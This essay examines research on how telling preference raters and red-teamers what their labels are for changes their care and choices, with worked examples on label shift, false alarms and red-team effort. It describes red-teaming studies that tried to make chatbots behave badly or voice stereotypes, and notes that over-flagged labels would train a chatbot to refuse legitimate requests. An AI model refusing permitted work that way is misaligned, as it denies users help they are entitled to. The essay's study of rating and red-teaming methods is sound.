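In the model of the rater's choice, the second explanation means that a cancelled project lowers k, the perceived chance that someone will use the next label. Suppose a rater starts out 90 per cent confident and gives that belief as much weight as the experience of two projects. One cancellation lowers the confidence to 1.8 / 3, or 60 per cent. In the invented example, where usefulness was worth 2 cents a label and the threat of a check 4 cents, care would fall from 0.60 to 0.53. With no threat of a check, it would fall by a third, from 0.20 to 0.13. If the rater accepts that the old labels served another purpose, the project counts as a success and confidence rises from 90 to 93 per cent.

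The two explanations call for different remedies. An apology or a bonus might restore goodwill, but it would give raters no reason to expect anyone to use their next batch of labels.

### Labels that a developer later drops

Raters who are told in advance that their labels will be discarded have less reason to do the job carefully. If they learn this only afterwards, their next job may still have a real purpose and normal checks. The news affects that job through their opinion of the employer and how likely they think the next labels are to matter.

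Developers often decide which preference labels to keep only after raters have finished, so a rater can do the work properly and still have the label discarded. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a test set for reward models, removed 15 per cent of its samples because the annotators could not agree on the better output. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, Llama 3's developers filtered out comparisons between similar responses before training a reward model.

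In *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025), Ngo reports that the recruiting firm Mercor closed a project involving thousands of contractors and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. The contractors learned that the project was over, not that their past work was useless. If they then worked less carefully, the pay cut alone could explain it.

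The archive experiment resembles preference rating in that the follow-up task involved making judgements. But Chadi and colleagues measured how many judgements people gave, not how accurate they were. Someone who stopped after 14 questions may have considered each one as carefully as someone who answered 22. Most raters are also paid for continuing, whereas the archive workers had already earned their fee. A discouraged rater who needs the income might complete just as many comparisons but read less of each answer. That would damage the dataset more than stopping early, but the experiment could not detect it.

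### Wikipedia editors whose changes disappeared

On Wikipedia, any editor can undo, or revert, another editor's change. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 that nobody had reverted, taking one edit per person and excluding vandalism. In the following week, activity fell by about 0.1 standard deviations among editors who had been reverted and rose by about 0.3 among the others. Reverted editors were also less likely to be editing eight weeks later. Activity fell most among newcomers.

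The editors who stayed seemed to do better work. Overall, about 11 per cent of edits were reverted, and the share of an editor's edits that were reverted fell by about 4 percentage points after a revert. Part of the improvement came from caution, since reverted editors changed fewer words at a time and removed less long-standing text. But they also added more words per day that survived later revisions, even when Halfaker and colleagues included the editors who had left.

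This is weak evidence that learning their work was wasted makes people more careful. The reverts were not randomly assigned, and editors whose edits were unusually contentious one week would probably have had fewer reverted the next week anyway. Editors can also learn from a revert that someone objected to a particular change, whereas raters who hear that a model has been cancelled get no such feedback on their labels.

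Telling raters which of their labels were dropped for disagreement would be more like a revert, and could have a similar mixed effect. Some would read more carefully, but others might try to avoid having more labels dropped by choosing whichever answer they expected most raters to prefer. Their guesses would raise agreement, but their labels would no longer record their own preferences.

### Giving the old work another purpose

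The new-purpose group answered 8.5 more questions than the futile group, and 3.9 more than the group reminded of the original purpose. Chadi and colleagues conclude that the new purpose fully made up for the loss of the original one. In their business blog article *Meaningless work threatens job performance*, they write that employees seem to "forgive" an employer who can offer a new purpose.

The new purpose was real, as the archive job was also a wage experiment, which Jeworrek and Mertins later published as *Wage delegation in the field* (2019). An earlier version, *Do Self-Determined Wages Really Improve Employees Performance?*, reports that some workers could choose their own wage after the first hour, and that they performed about 12 per cent better than those who received the same wages without a choice.

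However, the message may also have made the next task seem more worthwhile, because it told people that data about their work were useful for research on employment just before asking them to answer questions about the workplace for research. That would explain why this group answered more questions than people who still believed in the original purpose. A company that told raters their old labels had helped with an unrelated project might see a smaller benefit.

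Developers can sometimes find a real use for preference labels they first rejected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved when its researchers relabelled and used some of the preference pairs that an automated filter had discarded. It adds that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless. Comparisons on which raters disagreed could also help a developer find unclear instructions. Telling raters about such uses would be honest only if someone had actually used the labels that way.

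How people learn that their work was undone may also matter. Halfaker, Song and colleagues (2011), in *NICE*, tested changes to the screen that Wikipedia editors use to revert other people's edits. One version warned editors when the person they were reverting was a newcomer. Newcomers reverted by editors who saw this warning were 20 percentage points less likely to cut back substantially on editing articles in the next month (p < 0.05). Another version added a box for sending the person a message. Newcomers reverted through that version were 33 percentage points more likely to show a substantial decline in the quality of their edits (p < 0.05).

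Those results rest on small groups. The warning comparison involved 34 newcomers and 56 controls, and only 26 reverting editors supplied the data for the whole trial. One tactful or abrasive editor could have affected several newcomers, so their responses were not independent. The trial supports testing ways to tell raters that their labels were dropped, but the poor results with the message box suggest that not every personal message will help.

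## What people do when told their choices will train an AI

Telling raters what their labels are for can change which labels they choose as well as how carefully they read. Researchers have tested for a similar change in bargaining games by telling some players that an AI would learn from their choices. Like many preference comparisons, these games have no correct answer.

### Refusing money to teach a machine

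In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, such as $2 out of $10, but people often refuse less than about 30 per cent of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as the responder. The proposer was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the other half. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".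 The 103 people in the control group played the same game but were told nothing about training.

The training group refused more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01) and about as many of the fair ones. Self-interest could explain this. A player who teaches an AI that low offers will be refused can expect better offers later, and the researchers had promised to triple the bonus rate in the later session.

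The second experiment therefore added 107 people who were told that other participants would face the AI they trained, but they would not. Another 127 trained an AI they would face themselves, and 101 formed the control group. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the control group did, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. They also refused more fair offers, probably because they were less willing to take $4.

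The paper plots acceptance rates. The table instead gives the gaps in standard deviations, roughly converted from the paper's test statistics. A standard deviation here measures how much individual players differed.

| Whom the AI would face | People in the group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers | Drop in acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player (first experiment) | 110 | 0.36 | No clear drop |
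| The player (second experiment) | 127 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other participants (second experiment) | 107 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The drops of 0.62 and 0.69 are about as large as the gap in the Hangzhou data-entry experiment between students who thought their work was needed and those who thought it was redundant.

But players gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5 per cent of their share in one randomly drawn round. If each offer came up equally often, someone who accepted everything could expect 17.5 cents, and someone who refused every unfair offer 12.5 cents, so teaching the AI to be fair cost at most about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. But preference raters usually give up nothing by choosing the answer they think an AI ought to give, so the small stakes are little reason to doubt that the result applies to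 them.

### Why the players changed

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same change across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis.

Players who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which players learned that nobody in the study would face the AI. The results were very similar, so this hope is unlikely to be their main reason for training it.

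The webcam picture might also have made people feel watched, which may have led them to act more fairly. Players still gave up money when the researchers removed the picture in another test, according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology. But those players may still have felt watched, because they knew an AI was learning from their choices.

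Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that players may not have been thinking about the future. The team did not ask players about their motives. He suggested that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports that suggestion. Players trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. In a follow-up session, they or other participants would make offers to that AI. Accepting low offers would earn players more immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers later, but players still refused unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. However, the refusals don't prove this, because players could have deliberately given up earnings to teach the AI to reject unfair offers.

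### The change outlasted the training

Some players returned two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues told them that their choices would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one earlier kept refusing unfair offers as they had before. The researchers conclude that refusing had become a habit.

Players may also have wanted to be consistent, or come to see low offers as less acceptable after refusing several. Whichever explanation is right, this kind of carry-over would cause trouble for a company that moves raters between projects. For example, raters might spend a week on comparisons that the company describes as safety work, then start a project meant to record which writing style people enjoy. They may keep favouring cautious answers, even though the company has stopped mentioning safety.

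Players who learned that their choices no longer trained anything did not go back to playing like people who had never heard about training. Similarly, raters who are told that their labels will be discarded might read less carefully but still choose the kind of answer they think an AI should give.

### Players who already knew

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a less consistent result from a different game, the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The dictator made 30 choices, each between two divisions. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made one more division on the dictator's behalf, with real money at stake.

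Some dictators also learned that their choices would train the algorithm for a future pair of players. This did not make them less selfish, even when they would later earn extra money that depended on the future pair's earnings. They became fairer when the researchers added a 50 per cent chance of swapping that later payment with the other player's, so that a dictator who taught the algorithm to be selfish might end up with less money.

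This result doesn't necessarily contradict the ultimatum results, because the comparison groups differed. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about it. In the dictator games, everyone knew that an algorithm would learn from their choices, and the message added only that those choices would affect more people. The null result therefore applies only to widening the consequences of training, not to whether the dictators would have been more selfish had they known nothing about an algorithm.

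Preference raters are more like the dictators, since they can usually guess what their labels are for. Telling them that millions of people will use the chatbot may not change their choices much. A message that their labels make AI safer could have a larger effect, because it names a quality that the answers should have. Neither game included such a message.

### Most people did not read the details

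In the first ultimatum experiments, players saw the message that their choices would train an AI in every round, so they could hardly miss it. Companies more often put such information in a consent form. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested whether players who could skip the details would still change their behaviour.

Most players agreed to let their choices train an AI for future participants, but most chose not to read how it would use them. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, players spent about as long on detailed disclosures as on brief ones, and the two had similar effects on their choices. Players probably skimmed the detailed disclosures, so a company is unlikely to change raters' choices more by explaining the purpose in more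 detail.

The players chose whether to read, so the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. To take an invented example, suppose 20 per cent of players refuse 80 per cent of unfair offers and the rest refuse 50 per cent, whether or not they read the text. If all the stricter players read it and no one else does, readers will refuse 30 percentage points more of the unfair offers than non-readers, even though the text has no effect.

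But in that case non-readers should also refuse less than the uninformed group, which contains both kinds of player and would refuse 56 per cent on average. Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers and uninformed players behaved similarly. This counts somewhat against the explanation but does not rule it out, because a difference of 6 points is easy to miss. A fairer test would compare everyone who had the chance to read, whether or not they took it, with everyone who did not have the chance.

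A dataset from raters who could skip the message may therefore mix labels from people who had the purpose in mind with labels from people who clicked past it. If the people who read the message are also more careful in general, and the developer gives more weight to careful raters, the finished model will lean further towards the readers' view of what an AI should do.

### When the click becomes an instruction

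Music ratings resemble preference labels more than offers of money do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player and were told different things about how it learned their tastes. People told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

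The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This changed nearly every kind of behaviour measured, which the researchers take as evidence that participants were doing more than trying to please them. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored songs they liked so that the platform would not recommend too many similar ones.

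For those listeners, a "like" was partly an instruction about what to play next. A preference label can also become partly an instruction about how a chatbot should behave. A rater might enjoy a blunt answer but choose the polite one because a chatbot that learns from the choice will talk to other people too. Most raters have less to gain than the listeners did, since they aren't shaping their own recommendations, but the players who trained an AI for strangers changed their choices without that incentive.

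### More agreement and the wrong answer

Companies often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but telling raters what their labels are for can raise agreement while moving the labels away from what the company wanted to measure.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives a time and tells the user to reheat the rice thoroughly. The other adds several warnings and advises throwing the rice away if in doubt. The company wants to know which answer people would rather receive. With no stated purpose, 60 of 100 raters choose the short answer and 40 choose the cautious one. If the company picks two raters at random from a large pool like this, the chance that they agree is

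0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52.

The company then tells similar raters that their labels will make AI safer. They read just as carefully, but 35 of the 60 who would have chosen the short answer now choose the cautious one, because they think a safe AI ought to give it. The split becomes 25 to 75, and the chance of agreement rises to

0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

The message reverses the preference that the reward model learns, but a company that measured only agreement would conclude that the message had improved the labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60 to 40 split without the message puts the short answer 0.41 points ahead, and the 25 to 75 split with it puts the short answer 1.10 points behind. A majority vote among three raters makes the error more consistent. The short answer would win about 65 per cent of such votes without the message and about 16 per cent with it.

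If careless raters click at random, they pull the split towards 50–50. Making them more careful would increase the existing majority, but could not turn a majority for the short answer into a majority for the cautious one. So when telling raters what their labels are for reverses a clear majority, label shift is a more likely cause than greater care. This test fails if careless raters share a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer.

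*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) varied how much of a conversation raters saw, rather than what they were told about the purpose of their labels. Workers judged replies in 40 conversations about films. Those who could not see the earlier conversation rated more replies as useful than those who saw all of it, and they agreed with each other more (0.64 against 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When workers judged whether a reply was relevant, hiding the conversation also made ratings more positive, but it lowered agreement. Since agreement rose in one case and fell in the other, it is evidently a poor guide to whether ratings have drifted.

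Telling raters what their labels are for could also lower agreement between them. Treiman and colleagues point out that fairness has a relatively clear meaning in the ultimatum game but a disputed one in most other settings. If raters are told their labels are for "safety", one might think of refusing dangerous requests and another of avoiding offensive jokes, which would shift their labels in different directions.

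### Bias or better judgement

If the company wants to learn people's ordinary preferences, the 35 raters who switched made the data worse. Lauren Treiman, who led the ultimatum studies, gives the example of people who drive with special care because they are training a self-driving car. She suggests that a car trained to drive perfectly might be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. Similarly, a chatbot trained only by people on their best behaviour might give users answers they don't want, such as a simple answer about rice with too many warnings.

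If the company wants considered judgements about how an AI should behave, the same 35 switches could be an improvement. People often want things they would not recommend to others. A rater who enjoys a flattering answer may think, on reflection, that a chatbot should not flatter people. Asking such raters to forget that an AI will learn from their choices would remove the consideration the company wants them to weigh.

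This defence assumes that raters think more when they know the purpose, but the ultimatum studies give little support for that. If Treiman and colleagues are right that people training an AI rely on intuition, a safety message may produce a quick preference for whatever sounds safest. Raters' reasons would help to distinguish such a preference from careful thought. For example, a rater who chooses the cautious answer about rice because reheated rice can cause food poisoning, rather than because the answer contains more warnings, has considered the question.

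Raters' ordinary preferences may also be an unreliable target. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 raters compared AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the chosen answer with the rejected one. Raters missed many of the swaps, and even those who later described the trick in a questionnaire had missed most of theirs. Some of this could be inattention, but it suggests that many raters have only weak preferences. If so, telling them that their choices will train an AI may create a preference where they had hardly any, which is harder to call bias than overriding a firm one.

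A company that knows which standard it wants raters to apply can teach it directly instead of hoping that a message about purpose will lead them to it. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers taught raters to calculate a particular score for each stretch of behaviour in a delivery game, let them practise with feedback, and then asked for 50 comparisons. This kind of training also shifts labels, but towards a standard that the company has written down and can check.

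Researchers sometimes hide a study's aims from the workers labeling its data, as Siro and colleagues did to prevent bias. This is a narrower precaution than hiding what the labels are for, because a company could tell raters that their choices will train a chatbot without saying which kind of answer it hopes they will choose.

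## What preference raters and red-teamers are told

The instructions for Community Alignment, a public preference dataset, mention a purpose without suggesting which answers to prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) prints them in full. The 3,603 raters, in five countries, were told to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider "what you think the company or others might value". Further down, among tips about scrolling to the bottom of the page, they were told that their input "will help shape the future of AI-generated content".

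That sentence tells raters what their labels are for, but only vaguely, since it names neither the company nor a safety use. It may also work against the instruction to ignore other people's values, because players in the ultimatum games refused more unfair offers when they knew an AI would learn from them. All the raters worked from the same instructions, so the data cannot show whether the sentence changed anyone's choices.

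Commercial guides can be more specific about good answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents for hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply is helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less. Contractors must escalate any task "with potential safety concerns", but safety is not the stated purpose of the ratings in the passages Cox quotes.

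Telling raters what their labels are for has less room to change their choices when the criteria are specific. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, asked those working on multilingual prompts to penalise replies in the wrong language and those working on code to check for readable comments. A rater who hears that the labels serve AI safety has little reason to apply either rule differently. De Langis and colleagues asked their raters only to read both responses carefully and decide "which is more helpful". A rater with safety in mind could interpret that instruction quite differently.

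Academic and government studies usually need informed consent, which involves some disclosure. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people test whether they are talking to an AI, told participants that the researchers might use their data in publications or reports and that only a few people would see the raw data. This disclosure did not cover who might benefit from their answers.

It is hard to say how typical these examples are. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing and found that papers often omit how researchers trained and paid their annotators. The audit sorts what papers should report into seven groups, including recruitment, pay and quality control, but none is devoted to what annotators were told about the purpose of the work.

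### Instructions for red-teamers

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, of which 38 involved human testers and the rest automated ones. Instructions for human testers usually open with a clear goal. In 2022, for example, Anthropic told crowdworkers that their goal was "to make the AI behave badly". That line describes the task but not what happens to the results.

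Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises whose incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Among the exercises with human testers, they list twelve that offered money and two that offered some other incentive. These counts do not show how often testers hear an appeal to safety, because an exercise can combine such an appeal with pay.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), the researchers did state a safety purpose. They asked people in South Korea who are targets of stereotypes about regional universities to try to elicit those stereotypes from AI systems. Before the task, they introduced red-teaming as "a proactive safety mechanism" for finding weaknesses before deployment. They also surveyed participants' psychological state before and after the task and added a meditation break.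 The introduction was part of the standard procedure, so the study did not test its effect.

Red-teamers can probably guess that their work is related to safety. But when a stranger pays them to coax hateful text out of a chatbot, they may also wonder whether the aim is to prevent such text or to produce more of it. A safety message could help simply by removing that doubt.

### Working for "the client"

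Some data workers do not know whose AI they are training. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a worker under the pseudonym Katya. The recruiting firm Mercor hired her to write sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Managers referred only to "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. She enjoyed the work anyway, because it was interesting and paid well.

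The project stopped two days after she started, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. She accepted with the sudden loss of the first job still on her mind, and the introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her pay and need for work evidently mattered more to that decision than what would happen to the labels.

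One worker's experience cannot show how common such secrecy is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. It describes working conditions that include an opaque chain of contractors and restrictive non-disclosure agreements, but its main findings do not include the share of workers who don't know their client or the purpose of their work.

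The survey does suggest what workers may assume their labels are for. Fifty-two per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. In the model of the rater's choice, someone who believes this might place a negative value on a careful label. If usefulness is worth minus 1 cent instead of plus 2 in the earlier invented example, and the threat of a check is still worth 4, care falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Giving such a rater a believable safety purpose might then help more than it would with someone who started out neutral. But the survey did not measure whether these beliefs affected anyone's work, and a union's survey may attract people who are unhappy with their jobs.

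Even if telling raters what their labels are for makes them want to take more care, they may lack the time or knowledge to do so. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

Raters sometimes hear how well they are doing. For *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, trainee raters received individual reports on their errors and attended group debriefings. Only those whose labels agreed closely enough with expert labels went on to the real work. The Community Alignment researchers say they mostly responded to poor work with extra guidance, but they also removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks. Raters learn from this kind of feedback whether they did the job properly,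 but those who did still don't learn whether anyone used their labels.

### Why warnings are often vague

Safety work can expose people to descriptions of violence, abuse and self-harm, so the job description may need to include a warning. Two studies examined how task designers disclose these risks.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and 7 from universities. Some worried that a detailed warning would prime workers to see the content in a particular way. Others expected it to put off certain kinds of people and bias the sample, or to shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. One turned off a platform's filter for sensitive tasks because the research needed people who were sensitive to the material. Company rules did little to counter these pressures. A designer whose employer had a disclosure policy said that "there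 would be no consequences" for failing to inform workers.

The same worries apply to telling raters what their labels are for, but some designers thought that openness improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately. Another thought that clear information would make workers more interested and less inclined to guess. These are impressions without a comparison group, and the short answers could have come from upsetting content rather than the missing warning.

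Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, held one-to-one design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 people who worked for crowdsourcing platforms. Workers wanted specific warnings, respect from platforms for their choices about what they would see, and the ability to stop partway through a task without penalty. Some asked for partial pay if they stopped, and several asked for higher pay overall. Some wanted a reply when they complained about a poor warning, and one said that a reply "makes me feel heard". The sessions were about risk, so they provide little evidence about how much workers want to know the purpose of a task.

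Workers said that warnings affected which tasks they accepted. One cared most about pay but took only tasks whose description they could "stomach". Another looked for tasks that seemed fun. Some designers feared that higher pay would tempt people to accept content that would harm them. This evidence all comes from interviews, and a search of preprints since 2025 found no randomised test of such warnings.

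If warnings do change who accepts a task, they could also change the ratings. Suppose that 30 of 100 workers find hateful language especially upsetting and mark 60 per cent of borderline answers as harmful, while the other 70 mark 30 per cent, for an overall rate of 39 per cent. If a warning drives away half of the more sensitive group, the overall rate falls to about 35 per cent, even though the remaining workers rate as they did before. A warning that protects workers may therefore make a chatbot look slightly safer.

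### How a safety message might change harm ratings

A safety message might keep red-teamers working through distressing material for longer. This is a conjecture based on the tumour-cell experiment, in which telling people the purpose led them to label more images, though images of cells are rarely upsetting. People who believe that their distress protects others might also continue when they should stop. In the interviews for *Locating Risk*, one task designer recalled a worker who said that the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. A company that appeals to safety should therefore make it easy for red-teamers to stop.

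The message might also attract people who already care about the harms of AI. This is also a conjecture, based on the Zooniverse experiment, where a sentence in the invitation may have changed who took part. They might search harder for failures. They might also judge borderline answers more harshly, which would partly offset the effect of a warning that had deterred sensitive people.

Raters who hear that their work makes AI safer might mark more answers as harmful, though this is also a conjecture. They may think that missing a dangerous answer is worse than flagging a harmless one, or that the people running a safety project want to find problems. The invented example below shows the possible downside. Raters judge 1,000 answers, 50 of which are harmful under the company's written policy.

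| | No stated purpose | Safety message |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers marked harmful | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers marked harmful | 19 of 950 | 57 of 950 |
| All answers marked harmful | 59 | 102 |
| Share of those marks that are correct | 68% | 44% |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 97.1% | 93.8% |

With the safety message, raters catch five more harmful answers and wrongly flag 38 more harmless ones. The model's apparent rate of harmful answers rises from 5.9 to 10.2 per cent, although the true rate stays at 5 per cent.

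Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their readiness to answer yes. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of harmful answers that raters mark as harmful and F is the share of harmless answers that they mark as harmful. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is 2.90 without the message and 2.84 with it. The raters have become readier to mark answers as harmful, but no better at telling which ones are. More careful reading would normally raise H and lower F.

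A company may accept extra false alarms if missing a harmful answer could have very serious consequences, but it should apply the same standard to every model it compares. If it adds the safety message after testing an old model but before testing a new one, the new model may look worse for that reason alone. If the company trains a chatbot on the marks, the 57 harmless answers that were flagged will make the chatbot refuse requests it should answer.

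This calculation requires a policy that defines which answers are harmful. Without one, nobody can tell whether the extra marks are false alarms or real harms that the first group missed.

### When a red team finds little

Careless preference raters pull a split towards 50–50, whereas a careless red-teamer makes the model look safer, because an attempt made without effort usually fails. The expected number of successes is roughly

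successes = n·g·s,

where n is the number of attempts, g is the share that testers make in earnest, and s is the chance that an earnest attempt succeeds. The company can count attempts and successes, but it can't work out g and s separately from those counts. Twenty successes in 1,000 attempts could mean that testers always tried hard and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. They could equally mean that testers tried hard on a fifth of their attempts and succeeded on 10 per cent of those.

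Results are also hard to interpret when red-teamers find nothing. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent, by a standard rule of thumb. But if only one attempt in five was earnest, just 60 count, and the limit rises to 3/60, or 5 per cent. A company that assumed full effort could release a model on which attacks succeed five times as often as the limit it calculated. Attempts by the same tester also tend to be similar, which makes the failures even weaker evidence that the model is safe.

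A drop in testers' effort can also look like progress. Suppose earnest attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time against both an old model and a new one. Testers of the old model believe the company will act on their findings, and 80 per cent of their 1,000 attempts are earnest. Testers of the new model have heard that the company ignored the last round, and only 40 per cent of their 1,000 attempts are earnest. The first group finds about 80 failures and the second about 40. The company might credit its new safeguards with halving the risk, even though only the testers' effort changed.

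Testers may find little because the model is robust, not because they are lazy. If so, a company that withholds their bonuses or replaces them will penalise people who did the job well. Those who remain will learn that they need something to report, and may mark borderline answers as harmful or keep reporting variations of a failure they already know.

Instructions can change red-teaming results even when testers' effort stays the same. Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers to test 45 versions of red-team instructions on five models, with 20,812 usable results. Changing the type of risk named in the instructions typically altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. The researchers conclude that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and recommend that evaluators disclose what they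 told testers. The experiment involved no human testers and did not vary appeals to safety, so it cannot be used to estimate how such appeals would affect people.

One way to separate the testers' effort from the model's robustness is to give the same testers a second model with known weaknesses, much as gold questions are used to check raters. If experts succeed on 20 per cent of attempts against the second model and the testers on only 10 per cent, the testers' low count on the first model probably understates its weaknesses too. This works only if the testers can't tell which model is which and the two models' weaknesses are about equally hard to find.

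## How careless preference labels are caught, and what they cost

Careful raters often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so a rater who disagrees with the majority may have been careless or may have different tastes.

Even a careful rater sometimes has to guess. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of preference labels, and found six sources of unreliable labels. For example, the form had no "both are bad" option, so raters who disliked both answers had to pick one at random, and telling them what their labels were for would not have helped.

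### Where the noise figures come from

Papers on preference data often report that more than 20 per cent of labels are noise, but most of the figures behind this claim do not measure carelessness. They therefore do not show that carelessness is common enough for telling raters the purpose of their labels to improve the data much.

Liu, Wang and colleagues cite four earlier papers for noise above 20 per cent. The underlying numbers are in a table in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which lists all four papers under reward models. They are the rates at which a reward model's choice differed from the human label, which were 21 to 27 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts, about 35 per cent for the WebGPT question-answering dataset and 36 to 37 per cent for Meta's own data. Even if every rater was careful, a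 model can fail to predict people's choices because the model is poor or because people differ.

Only one entry in the table, the range of 19 to 37 per cent, measures disagreement between people. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Two voters disagreed 19 per cent of the time when both picked a winner, and 37 per cent of the time when a tie counted as a third verdict. Gao and colleagues describe these voters as crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues call them experts.

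Two voters also disagree more often than either one departs from the more popular answer, since either could be the one who departs. If each voter independently picks the more popular answer with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 81 per cent then implies that q is about 89 per cent, so each voter departs from the more popular answer about 11 per cent of the time, which differences in taste could fully explain.

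A second common estimate of the share of wrong labels is 25 per cent, for Anthropic-HH. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite two papers that put the share above that level. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reached about the same number with a training method that tolerates wrong labels and estimates how many there are. But such a method may have trouble telling a mistake from a label that reflects unusual tastes.

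These figures do set a rough upper limit on carelessness. A random click is right half the time, so for carelessness alone to make 25 per cent of labels wrong, raters would have to click at random on half of all comparisons. The true share of random clicks could be anywhere from almost none to half.

### What random clicks do to the data

Suppose careful raters match an agreed reference answer 75 per cent of the time, and the rest of their choices reflect taste or honest mistakes. If a share s of all labels are random clicks, the overall match is

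0.75(1 − s) + 0.5s.

The table shows the result for three values of s. It also shows how often a majority vote of three raters matches the reference, and how a true 90 per cent preference for one answer would appear in the labels.

| Random clicks | One label matches | Majority of three matches | A 90% preference appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 81% | 86% |
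| 20% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Cutting the share of random clicks from 20 to 10 per cent therefore raises the match by only 2.5 points for single labels and 3 points for majority votes. Most of the mismatch comes from careful raters, and telling them what their labels are for would not remove that part.

The majority-vote figures assume that raters' errors are independent, which is optimistic because some pairs are hard for everybody. At the other extreme, suppose careful raters always match the reference on half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Without random clicks, single labels would still match 75 per cent of the time, but majority votes would do no better, because adding raters doesn't help on pairs that split evenly. Cutting random clicks from 20 to 10 per cent would then raise the majority's match rate from 73.6 to only 74.6 per cent.

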